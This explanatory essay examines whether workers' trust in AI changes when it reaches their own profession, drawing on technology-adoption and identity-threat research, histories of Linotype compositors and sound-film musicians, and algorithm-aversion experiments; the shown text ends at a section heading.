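# How trust in AI changes when it reaches one's own profession

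## Adoption, trust and professional identity: the ideas needed

Researchers in psychology, economics and information systems (the field that examines how people and organisations use computers) study attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) at work. They measure who takes up AI tools, how far users rely on them, and what people expect the tools to do to their jobs. Much of the recent work concerns generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request.

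A common observation is that early adopters of a new technology often like it until it does the work that earns them their living or reputation. Suppose a translator of novels uses a chatbot to draft her letters to the tax office and an image generator to make pictures for her website, work that an accountant and an illustrator used to do for her. She recommends both tools to friends. Then her publisher proposes that the chatbot write the first draft of the next novel and that she correct it for a lower fee, and her enthusiasm stops. Her objection might be self-interested, well informed, or based on an idea of what translating is for, and these are hard to tell apart from outside.

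The question is whether people's trust in AI changes when it reaches their own profession and, if so, why. The evidence comes from experiments, surveys of the whole workforce, two older trades where new machines were introduced, and professions now working with AI, including software, medicine and mathematics. Some of it goes against the idea that trust changes.

### Who adopts early

The sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt a new idea compared with others in their community. The number of new adopters in each period tends to follow a bell curve, while the running total follows an S-shaped curve. Rogers divided the bell curve at the average adoption date and at standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, from that date. Innovators are the first 2.5%, who adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date. They are followed by early adopters (13.5%),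 the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). These percentages come from the shape of the bell curve, and they fit a real population only if everyone in it eventually adopts. In everyday use, an early adopter is anyone who takes up a technology before most of their peers.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve because people hear about a technology from those who already use it. It speeds up as each adopter tells others, then slows when few people remain to tell. Early adopters are especially influential because their peers respect them and ask their opinion before trying something new. They keep that respect by choosing well, so their peers have reason to listen when they turn against a technology.

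In the studies that Rogers reviewed, many of them about farmers, earlier adopters had more schooling, higher social status and larger farms or firms than later ones. Money explains part of this, because the first to adopt often make the largest profits and a wealthy farmer can absorb the loss when a new method fails. The people who most need an innovation's benefits are often the last to get them. Age was not consistently related to how early people adopted.

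Generative AI has followed much of this pattern, except that its users are also younger. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that 12% used generative AI for their job in 2024, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports much higher use among Korean workers, 51.8%, and there too it rises with education and income. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), a survey of 18,000 Danish workers, found that ChatGPT users already earned slightly more before it existed, even allowing for their shorter work experience. Differences in pay or mood between users and non-users are therefore weak evidence of what AI did to either group.

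The strongest predictor of whether people use AI is the kind of work they do. Economists define an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Henseke found that exposure strongly predicts uptake, and that the link is stronger among workers who have a university education, do abstract tasks such as analysis and writing, or have a say in how their workplace runs. Workplace size did not affect the link. In American figures that Henseke cites, nearly half of workers in computing and mathematical occupations, which include software developers, used generative AI, compared with one in eight in personal services.

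This shows that people, on the whole, use AI most where it can do most of their work, rather than keeping it away from their own jobs and enjoying it elsewhere. If something changes when AI reaches a profession, it must be in what people think of the tool. We cannot tell from exposure whether their opinion will be favorable, because exposure can be equally high for a worker whom AI makes faster and one whom it makes unnecessary.

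### Why people use a tool

The best-known account of why people use a computer system at work is the technology acceptance model. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) bases the model on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes a system would improve their job performance. Perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe using it would be free of effort. Davis developed six questions to measure each belief and tested them in two studies with 152 users of four programs.

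Usefulness correlated at 0.63 with people's reported current use and at 0.85 with the use they predicted for themselves, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for ease of use. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so usefulness accounted for about 40% of the differences in current use and ease of use for about 20%. The 0.85 deserves some caution, since the same people rated usefulness and predicted their own future use. The finding that usefulness matters more than ease of use has held up better. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) found that usefulness explained more than half of the variance in people's intentions after 14 weeks, while the small effect of ease of use faded.

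Later researchers added rival models, and Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight of them on employees of four organisations, whom they surveyed three times over six months. The eight explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intention to use a system. The team then merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which has four determinants:

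- Performance expectancy: the belief that the system will help one do better at work.
- Effort expectancy: how easy one expects the system to be.
- Social influence: the belief that people who matter think one should use it.
- Facilitating conditions: the belief that the organisation has the equipment and support that use requires.

Gender, age, experience and freedom to refuse change the strength of these effects. UTAUT explained 69% of the variance in the original data and 70% in two further organisations, but those figures mostly concern people's intentions to use the system. When Venkatesh and colleagues predicted actual use from intention and a sense of control over the system, they explained 35% to 39% of the variance. Other people's opinions affected intentions only where the employer made use compulsory, and that effect faded as users gained experience.

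Both models predict use well while largely leaving out feelings. The final version of Davis's model omits attitude, and in UTAUT neither attitude nor anxiety directly affects intention. Both models also treat usefulness as a benefit to the user. Venkatesh and colleagues' questionnaire statements for performance expectancy include getting more output from the same effort, seeming competent to coworkers, and having a better chance of a promotion or a raise.

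When the translator produces more with the same effort, the publisher needs fewer hours of her time. She can strongly agree that the chatbot speeds up her work and expect a lower fee for that reason. In Davis's terms, she finds the tool useful, and the model correctly predicts that she will use it. But her score doesn't measure whether she thinks it is replacing her. A survey of a system's users also misses everyone the system has already replaced.

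### Identity threat and three kinds of loss

Research on why people resist technology fills part of this gap. Its central idea is professional identity, which *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) describes as the skills, values, beliefs and experiences by which people define themselves in a professional role. An identity threat is a person's expectation that a technology will damage that self-definition, even if they keep their job.

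*The IT Identity Threat* (Craig, Thatcher and Grover, 2019) made the idea measurable. It defines the threat as "the anticipation of harm to an individual's self-beliefs" through the use of an information technology, and distinguishes three sets of beliefs that the technology can harm. Social identity is a person's sense of belonging to a respected group, and harm to it makes them feel less worthy. Role identity is the sense of doing a particular job well, and harm to it makes them feel less competent. Person identity is what makes someone feel like themselves across different settings, and harm to it makes them feel less authentic.

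They give the example of an invented professor, Pat, whose department makes online teaching compulsory. She worries that the university will need her less once it owns recordings of her lectures. She doubts that she can teach as well through a screen, and she sees talking in person as a sign that she values people. The software therefore threatens all three identities. A technology need not threaten all three, so the measure treats the three losses as separate parts. *When "Who I Am" Is Under Threat*, by George, Strauss and colleagues, also develops separate scales, for threats to an identity's value, its meaning and a person's ability to act on it.

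Respondents rate statements that the system makes them feel less respected by their peers, less sure of their skills, or less like the person they want to be. In two studies of students and faculty at a university in the southeastern United States, the resulting score predicted resistance to the technology. The setting limits how far this result generalizes. In the pilot study, for instance, 650 undergraduates rated an online portfolio system that they had to use to graduate, which is very different from a machine that does a person's life's work. Craig and colleagues also note that, instead of resisting, people may revise their idea of themselves to include the technology, and that they are more likely to do so if they believe they can change.

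Income is missing from this measure, which concerns self-esteem alone. A fuller account needs three losses:

- Income: less work, lower fees or no job.
- Standing: less respect from clients and colleagues, or a skill that no longer sets its owner apart.
- Meaning: the disappearance of the part of the work that made it worth doing.

Workers' professional identity can change even when their employment does not. Craig and colleagues imagine a workshop that requires its woodworkers to use computer-controlled lathes. The woodworkers might keep their jobs and wages and still find that they had become people who work with computers.

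Danish data show something similar for AI on a national scale. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT, although employers had already reorganised tasks around producing content with AI and overseeing its output. An average can hide heavy losses in small groups, however, and Henseke cites early evidence from freelance platforms that demand has fallen for the kinds of work AI can do. It is also uncertain how much the work itself has changed. Across Europe in 2024, Henseke detected no effect of AI use on the tasks that workers reported losing or gaining, but it may have been too early for one to show.

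Loss of meaning and standing also depends on a person's position within a profession. In Melegati's interviews with 11 engineers at one software company, junior engineers felt their ownership of the work was threatened, while senior engineers felt their control over the code they were responsible for was threatened.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Headlines about whether a profession "trusts" or "accepts" AI often conflate four different things. Acceptance means using a technology or intending to use it. Trust in output is willingness to rely on what a system produces, with or without checking it. Favourability is how much a person likes or dislikes AI in general. Perceived threat is a person's expectation that AI will harm their own job, income or standing.

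A year after the publisher's proposal, the translator might answer four questions like this, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely):

| Measure | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Do you use AI in your work? | 5 | She corrects its drafts every working day, because the publisher no longer pays for anything else. |
| Trust in output | Would you send its draft to the printer unread? | 1 | It flattens jokes and loses track of who is speaking. |
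| Favourability | Do you have a good opinion of AI? | 2 | She still likes it for her tax letters. |
| Perceived threat | Do you expect AI to harm your career? | 5 | Her fee has already fallen. |

She would look like an enthusiast in a poll that measured only acceptance and like an opponent in one that measured only favourability. Averaging her four scores would be meaningless, since a high score on perceived threat is bad and a high score on acceptance may be neither good nor bad.

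Established questionnaires do not always separate the four. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, review several and offer their own four-item scale, based partly on Davis's model and UTAUT. They define a positive attitude as a belief that AI helps one's performance combined with a general acceptance of working alongside it, free of moral objections. Including moral objections improves on the older models, but a low total could then come from someone who thinks AI is useless or from someone who thinks it is useful but morally wrong. Sikorski and colleagues also cite research in which worry about competition for jobs was not clearly related to general fear of AI, which is a good reason to ask about the two separately.

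### Three explanations

If professionals do judge AI more harshly in their own field, there are three main candidates for the reason.

The simplest explanation for a translator's objection to a chatbot is that she fears for her income and status, because it lowers her fee and makes a rare skill common. Another is that she has spent twenty years learning where translations go wrong, so she sees faults that her publisher misses. Or she may object on principle, because she believes that a translated novel should be one person's reading of another person's book, however good the machine's version is.

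These overlap with categories that researchers already use. Golgeci, Ritala and colleagues (2024) list fear of AI, algorithm aversion and identity threat among the perspectives on why employees resist AI. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over a computer's under the same conditions. The term suggests a bias, but an insider's low opinion of AI may not be biased. Telling the two apart requires knowing how good the system's work is, which many opinion surveys do not measure.

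The three explanations lead to different predictions. As AI improves, distrust that comes from knowing its errors should shrink, fear for income should grow because the machine becomes a stronger competitor, and objections about the purpose of the work should stay roughly the same. Securing a profession's pay should ease the fear but leave the other two objections in place. Someone who objects on grounds of purpose should mind AI in the tasks they consider central to the job and welcome it in the paperwork, even when it does both equally well. People can hold all three views at once, and someone afraid for their income has a motive to express that fear as concern about quality.

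Professional knowledge can lower a person's trust in AI while making it seem more threatening. A reader who knows no Portuguese cannot tell whether a fluent English translation is accurate. A translator notices that the machine missed a joke in the third paragraph, so she trusts it less. She also sees that the other nine paragraphs are good, that they would have taken her a morning, and that the machine could not have written them a year earlier, so she fears it more. Her fee depends on the publisher's opinion of the draft, and the publisher may not notice the missed joke either.

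### How to read a survey

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from surveys of widely varying quality, and the most important thing to check is who answered. Henseke's data come from a random sample, in which chance decided whom the interviewers approached, so the 12% is a fair estimate for European workers as a whole. Sikorski and colleagues recruited Polish students through a QR code on a slide before classes, flyers in Facebook and LinkedIn groups, and university emails. Of the 296 students in the final sample, 114 studied psychology or cognitive science. In a self-selected survey like this one, people volunteer to take part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. Links between answers within such a group can still be informative, but its percentages may not hold for Polish students in general. Many surveys of single professions recruit in a similar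 way.

Wording matters as much in comparisons between years. Henseke puts the use of generative AI in one's job at 12% in 2024 and cites a separate estimate that three in ten European workers may have used "AI-powered tools" by 2025. Some of that difference is surely growth, but some may come from the broader phrase, and the two figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects. People also answer differently when asked about jobs in general than when asked about their own job, a difference known as the general-personal gap.

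Even when surveys use identical wording and random samples, opinion among users can shift because the users are different people. Rogers found that late adopters are more sceptical and often take up an innovation under pressure from others, so approval tends to fall as a technology spreads. Suppose that 10 of 100 workers use AI and 9 of them like it, an approval rate of 90%. Two years later, 60 use it. The same 9 still like it, as do 30 of the 50 newcomers, and each newcomer's opinion is the same as before they started. Approval among users has fallen to 39 out of 60, or 65%, without anyone changing their mind.

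## Compositors and musicians facing earlier machines

The evidence on older trades consists mostly of union resolutions, strikes, votes and counts of jobs. It shows whether workers accepted a machine and how threatened they felt by it, but much less about what they thought of the machine's work. Nobody polled printers in 1890 on their trust in typesetting machines.

Two American trades are especially well documented. The Linotype typesetting machine arrived in the late 1880s. Fifteen years later, most compositors, the printers who assembled type into lines and pages, were still in the trade and working shorter hours. Sound film arrived in the late 1920s, and cinema musicians lost about four-fifths of their jobs in eight years.

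### The Linotype and the typographical union

A hand compositor picked metal letters one at a time from a case and put them back after printing. A Linotype operator typed on a keyboard, and the machine cast each line of text as a single piece of metal. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, Barnett (1926) estimated that the average hand compositor set no more than 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a printer's measure of type) and the Linotype operator 4,000 to 6,000.

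By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada. Barnett calculated that, at four hand compositors per machine, they could have replaced 30,000. Many offices ran the machines in shifts, with about three operators for every two machines, which raises the figure to 45,000. But operators worked eight hours a day where hand compositors had worked ten, which lowers it to 36,000.

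The actual loss was far smaller. In 15 New York offices that had installed 293 machines by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two for each machine. Publishers had put many of their own printers at the keyboards, and these beginners were still slow. Cheaper typesetting also made publishers want more of it. Newspapers stopped buying "plate matter", the ready-made columns they had used to save on composition, and competition led them to print more pages. Barnett judged that after 1897 growing demand more than offset the labour the machines saved.

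A large share of these compositors belonged to the International Typographical Union. In 1888, when fewer than 100 machines were running, its convention recommended that local branches recognise the machines and try to have union members operate them for the same pay as hand compositors. A year later it ruled that only "practical printers" could run them. Members were reluctant at first, and the 1890 convention had to urge them to learn to use the machines.

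Local union branches agreed with employers on lower pay rates, called "learners' scales", for the weeks a printer spent learning the keyboard, and some branches bought or rented machines for practice. The union also kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely, because they learned faster than the displaced men, most of whom had to master the Linotype or leave the trade. Some hand compositors tried to compete with the machines by working for less. The union's president told the 1894 convention that this would take pay cuts of 40% to 60%, and that almost any unskilled job would then pay better.

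Typesetting machine operators in the ten largest American cities earned about 20% more an hour in 1904 than hand compositors had in 1891. More than 80% of union operators worked 48 hours a week or less, though they agreed that the faster work was more exhausting. The machines mainly hurt older men who could not type fast enough. Some moved to small towns that did not yet have the machines, and others gave up printing. Women made up about 15% of American printers and compositors in 1900, but only about 5% of machine operators in 1904.

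### How much the union's policy mattered

Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union for this outcome, but Barnett thought the machine itself mattered more than union strength. Non-union offices could hire anyone, yet they also put printers at the keyboards. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up. The operator's skill limited how much a Linotype could produce, and almost everything a hand compositor knew was still useful, except where each letter lay in the case. The union's achievement was to give its members the chance to show that they were the most profitable people to employ.

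Barnett's comparison with other trades supports this reading:

| Machine | Hand workers one machine could replace | Union's response | Demand for the product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | About 4 | Accepted it and claimed the operating jobs | Grew | Few printers left the trade |
| Stone-planer (smooths and shapes building stone) | 7 or 8 | Restricted or banned it in several cities | Did not grow | About half the stonecutters left the trade |
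| Automatic bottle machine | Many more | Did not fight it, and cut its members' piece rates to compete | Grew fast | Skilled bottle workers fell from nearly 10,000 to about 1,500 |

The bottle blowers were as accommodating as the printers but fared worst, because the automatic machine did not require their skill. Barnett therefore doubted that union policy explained much of the difference in jobs lost. He thought unions did better at protecting the pay of the hand workers who remained.

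The stonecutters also left a rare example of workers presenting a fear about jobs as a concern about quality. Some of them claimed that machine-planed stone rotted. Planing could bruise stone if the machine cut too deep, but people in the trade knew that properly planed stone lasted as long as hand-cut stone. In 1903 a local branch secretary wrote to the union's journal about a crumbling building in Pennsylvania. If it turned out that a machine had cut the stone, he wrote, "what a splendid lever we would have in condemning cut stone".

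### Computers in the composing room

The Linotype first took over plain text. Doughtery (1916) wrote in *The Evolution of the Printing Industry*, an article in the radical labour paper *Industrial Worker*, that compositors who arranged advertisements and other display work considered themselves safe. A later Linotype could switch quickly between typefaces, so it could do their work too. Doughtery was making a political case against employers, but it is plausible that craftsmen saw a machine take over their colleagues' tasks and assumed it would not reach their own.

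By the 1960s Linotype operators were themselves under threat from early typesetting computers, which worked out where each line should break, a task that had been part of the operator's skill. The New York branch of the union struck for 114 days in 1962–63 over automated typesetting, according to *Bert Powers, 84, Headed Union of Typographers*, The New York Sun's obituary of the branch's president. In 1965 the city's newspapers gave up the right to introduce new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*.

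In the same decade the *New York Post* installed an IBM computer that could in theory work ten times as fast as a Linotype operator. TIME's *Newspapers* reports that the printers refused to run it until the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, agreed to share the savings in wages. They wanted half, according to TIME's *Unions*, and Schiff got rid of the computer. Their dispute with her was over who would keep the money, not whether a computer should set type.

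The two sides reached a settlement in July 1974 that gave the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* the right to automate fully. *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes received job security in return. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, but that 96% support doesn't fully measure how they felt about the change. TIME's *The Press* describes an elderly printer singing "After You've Gone" to the crowded hall during the vote. The *Times* printed its last Linotype-set issue four years later.

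In the 1890s, employers needed the printers' skill to run typesetting machines. By 1974 the printers had much less skill to offer, so they bargained by using their power to delay the change. Lifetime job guarantees protected the people already employed but didn't preserve the trade for anyone else. Detroit's newspapers later offered about 90 workers with these guarantees $70,000 each to retire early, according to the Communications Workers of America, their union by then.

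### Musicians and the sound film

For about twenty-five years, recording and film were good for American musicians. *Musicians and Petrillo*, a 1953 history of their union, the American Federation of Musicians, concludes that early records created more demand for live music than they replaced. Silent films needed accompaniment, and cinemas increased the number of theatre musicians tenfold, to 22,000 by 1926. In the first years of radio, musicians played without pay because they valued the publicity.

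Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronised a record with the film, and Fox followed a year later with a system that put the sound on the film itself. For cinema owners, an orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000, plus running costs. Theatres employed roughly 22,000 musicians in 1926, more than 19,000 in 1929 and 4,100 by 1934. That is a loss of about 18,000 jobs, fewer than the 22,000 or so that the American Federation of Musicians reports.

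The Great Depression began in the middle of this collapse, so some of the jobs might have gone anyway, just as some recent layoffs in the games industry might have happened without AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) tried to isolate the effect of sound by studying Washington, where every cinema had installed sound equipment and where it believed the Depression had been mild. Cinemas for white audiences had cut 108 musicians, or 60%, and cinemas for Black audiences had cut 21, or 91%. The number of projectionists stayed about the same. Sound alone could therefore eliminate most cinema musicians' jobs, but data from one city cannot show how many more the Depression eliminated elsewhere.

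*The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, reproduces some of the individual cases the Bureau collected. One pianist had earned about $40 a week in a small cinema until October 1930. He had since taken the civil-service examination to become a translator, and his family sometimes did not know where the next day's food would come from.

Other people in the business did well. Songwriters moved to Hollywood on well-paid contracts. The union for projectionists and stage hands grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, partly because many cinemas now employed two licensed operators for each sound projector, whereas one operator and a boy had run each silent one. Studios created about 200 jobs for musicians at $500 a week, but only the best players could get them.

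### The campaign against "canned music"

Local branches in Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle, Chicago and elsewhere went on strike in 1928 but did not stop the layoffs, according to *Music History*, an account by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM. The St. Louis branch wanted musicians to stop recording altogether. The national president, Joseph Weber, refused because he believed that a union would make itself useless by opposing progress, and he feared that the studios would hire the best players away from it.

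Weber chose publicity instead, funded by a 2% levy on members. The union bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, and its 1930 advertisements depicted recorded music as an evil robot, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* describes. The campaign argued that mechanical music debased the art and avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. The cinema trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929) observed, though, that the advertisements did not oppose canned music outright.

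A New Zealand newspaper item, Poverty Bay Herald's *Canned Music* (1930), described Hollywood players earning £2 an hour from recorded music as lukewarm about the campaign. If musicians had objected only on artistic grounds, these players should have objected too. Their attitude fits a fear of losing income better than a principle about music, although musicians who felt strongly about live performance may have avoided studio work in the first place.

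More than three million people signed coupons in support of live music, and the campaign cost nearly a million dollars over two years. *Musicians and Petrillo* credits the campaign with slowing the loss of jobs, but the evidence is thin. It includes a newspaper's street interviews in which five of six New Yorkers said they would like the orchestras back. Signing a coupon was free, and audiences kept going to sound films.

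### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch, had never cared much for the argument about art. Since 1929 he had argued that musicians, unlike other displaced workers, made the thing that replaced them and could therefore stop making it. In 1937 he banned recording in Chicago for 18 months, which cost his members a quarter of a million dollars in wages. He became national president in 1940 and ordered members across the country to stop making records from 1 August 1942, except for the government's war effort.

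His real target was radio. Music filled nearly three-quarters of broadcasting time, and less than half of that music was live. In February 1943 the union proposed that record companies pay a fee on each disc into a fund for unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* calls the idea novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology. The companies refused to pay for musicians they had never employed.

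At first the record companies could wait. They had stocks of unreleased recordings, they could still record singers without bands, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press. They also had public support, with 73% of Americans in a Gallup poll wanting the government to take legal action against Petrillo. But Decca signed with the union in September 1943, and once shellac became easier to get, Decca had nearly all the new tunes. Columbia and RCA Victor risked losing their artists to it. In November 1944 they gave in, a month after Petrillo had turned down President Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

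The companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and five cents on most records. By the end of 1947 they had contributed more than $4.5 million, which the union spent on nearly 19,000 performances in schools, veterans' hospitals and other institutions. The concession was real but small beside what musicians had lost. Theatre musicians earned almost a million dollars a week in 1929, so more than four years of payments equalled about five weeks of their old wages, even before allowing for inflation.

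The royalties went to the fund for live performance, not to the musicians who made the records. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* calls the whole effort a war against recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages. The ban also hastened the decline of the big bands, according to *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, a university textbook chapter. Radio stations paid nothing extra. In 1949 only 301 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians throughout the year.

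### What the workers objected to

Neither trade resisted machines as such. The typographical union rented Linotypes for its members to practise on. Musicians welcomed records, silent film and radio while they brought work or audiences. Even the Chicago stonecutters, who shut down every planer in the city in 1899, went on working beside mechanical saws. The Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811, did not oppose all machinery either. Many were skilled knitters who earned their living on knitting frames. They attacked frames belonging to employers who cut pay or used the machines to make cheap, inferior stockings.

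It mattered whether the trade could influence the terms on which employers adopted the machine. Printers ran the Linotype, and a newspaper that lost them could not come out on time. Projectionists, who belonged to a different union from the musicians, ran cinema sound equipment. By 1931 Weber admitted that musicians could not close a single cinema by refusing to work. Petrillo had more power in 1942 because record companies still needed musicians to play, but that power was limited because existing records could replace musicians for years.

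Growing demand also affected the two trades differently, because it protects jobs only if meeting it takes more of the workers' time. Every extra newspaper column took more of a Linotype operator's time. One Fox executive said cinemas were doing 30% more business in mid-1929 than a year earlier, but an extra showing required no extra musicians. The historian James Kraft's *Stage to Studio*, reviewed in H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music*, describes sound technology as turning scattered craft work into a centralised industry.

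These explanations come with hindsight, and two trades cannot show which of them mattered most. Printers had a machine that needed their skill, a growing market and a strong position in newspaper offices, while cinema musicians had none of these and also faced a depression. The sample also leans towards strong unions, because they kept the records. Barnett's trades had some of the oldest and most powerful unions in the country, and workers without a union rarely appear in such studies. Unions bargain over pay and jobs, so their papers probably overstate fear for income among the three explanations and understate what individual members felt about their craft.

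Judgments of how the compositors fared also depend on the period considered. Barnett considered the Linotype's introduction complete in 1903, when the compositors seemed to have won. By July 1978, when the *New York Times* switched off its Linotypes, the typesetting job that compositors had fought to keep was disappearing too.

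## Experiments on one's own work and other people's

Union papers contain little evidence of what compositors thought of the Linotype's output, or whether they would have minded the same machine in someone else's trade. Psychologists and economists can test this more directly in experiments. They keep the machine the same, change whose job it threatens or whose judgement it competes with, and compare how people react.

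The cleanest test would have translators, accountants and illustrators each rate AI output of known quality from all three fields. The best-known experiments cover only parts of this design.

### Losing a job to a person or to a robot

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) compared how people react to workers losing their jobs to another person and to a robot or software. People tended to prefer that other workers lose their jobs to a person, but when they considered losing their own job, they tended to prefer losing it to a robot.

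The proposed reason is that being replaced by a robot hurts self-worth less than being replaced by a person. A translator whose publisher gives her next novel to a younger colleague may conclude that the colleague is better, but she may not measure herself against a chatbot. This matters little when the job is a stranger's, because people feel a threat to their own self-worth more easily than a threat to someone else's.

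Granulo and colleagues also found that people saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future than human replacements. According to Rotterdam School of Management, Puntoni's university at the time, people realise that a robot's advantage may be permanent and may make their skills obsolete. Fuchs concluded in a 2019 statement from the Technical University of Munich that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with self-esteem.

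This result is compatible with the idea that people turn against a technology when it reaches their own job, because the study compared two ways of losing a job, and someone can prefer losing it to a robot without wanting to lose it at all. The study also separates two of the losses that professionals fear, since being replaced by a robot can hurt income more and self-worth less.

The main weakness is that people were considering the prospect of losing a job, and those who have lost one may feel differently. The study also predates generative AI. A warehouse worker can think of a robot as a different kind of thing, like a crane, but a translator can compare a chatbot's draft with her own line by line, so losing her job to it may feel more like losing it to a colleague.

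### Losing faith after seeing an error

Psychologists had long studied whether people rely on a human forecast or on a formula, which is a smaller version of this problem. Formulas usually forecast better. In one review of 136 studies on predicting health and behaviour, they beat human forecasters by 10% on average. People often choose the human anyway, which is the algorithm aversion mentioned earlier.

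*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing a formula make mistakes makes people less willing to rely on it. In the first study, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played business school admissions officers. They used real application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

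The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's forecasts and their accuracy, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People who had seen the model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster. This happened across five studies with 2,367 participants. In one of them, participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain the result. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Many drivers, for example, would forgive themselves for choosing a slow route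 but stop trusting a GPS that did so.

If this tendency carries over to generative AI, it could by itself make professionals judge AI more harshly in their own field. A translator recognises more of a chatbot's errors in translation than in tax law, so she has more chances to lose trust in its translations, even if it is equally good at both. The errors are real, but she may still overreact to them. In the experiment, people who abandoned the better forecaster reduced their own expected bonus.

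However, the participants were not admissions officers, and the model did not threaten anyone's job. Its errors were also obvious once the true result appeared, whereas a translation has no single correct answer to compare it with.

Later work suggests that the aversion varies and can change. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people split about equally between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm in a range of settings.

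### Lay people and experts taking advice

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They measured the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

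Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 156.5 gives the advice a weight of 50%. Ignoring the advice means a weight of 0%, and adopting it completely means 100%.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others from people in an earlier study. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants predicted song rankings and romantic attraction. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

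In a later experiment, 403 people were asked to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Given a choice between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did.

Both groups were almost equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in a stranger's. People can therefore support an algorithm less when it reaches their own work without thinking any less of it.

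The last experiment compared 301 lay people recruited online with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, both before and after receiving advice. Lay people relied more on algorithmic advice than on human advice, while the professionals relied little on either. Lay people forecast more accurately than the professionals when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but the two groups were about equally accurate when it was labeled as coming from people.

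The usual reading is that experts pay for their pride. That may be right, but the advice itself was of mixed quality. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts by their error, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome:

| Question, in short | Advice | Outcome | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% likely | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
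| Will a North American or EU government impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% likely | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the UK formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% likely | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

Anyone who copied all three pieces of advice would have had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for answering "50%" every time. The professionals still did worse than the lay group with algorithmic advice, but three questions are too few to establish how much accuracy experts normally lose by ignoring an algorithm.

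The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were older and 67 of the 70 were men. Two of the four tasks, the photograph and the car sales, were outside their field, and the main analysis combined all four. The result is better evidence that these professionals resisted advice in general than that they distrusted machines in their own speciality. In older research that Logg and colleagues cite, experienced attorneys also gave less weight to advice than law students did.

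Fear for income cannot explain much of this, since the experiment put nobody's job at risk and the only prize was an entry in a raffle for an iPad. The professionals also had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The most likely explanation is confidence in their own judgement, which can look like expert knowledge but may be mistaken. When a radiologist overrules a computer's reading of a scan, it is similarly unclear whether the reason is knowledge or misplaced confidence.

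### Professionals given ChatGPT

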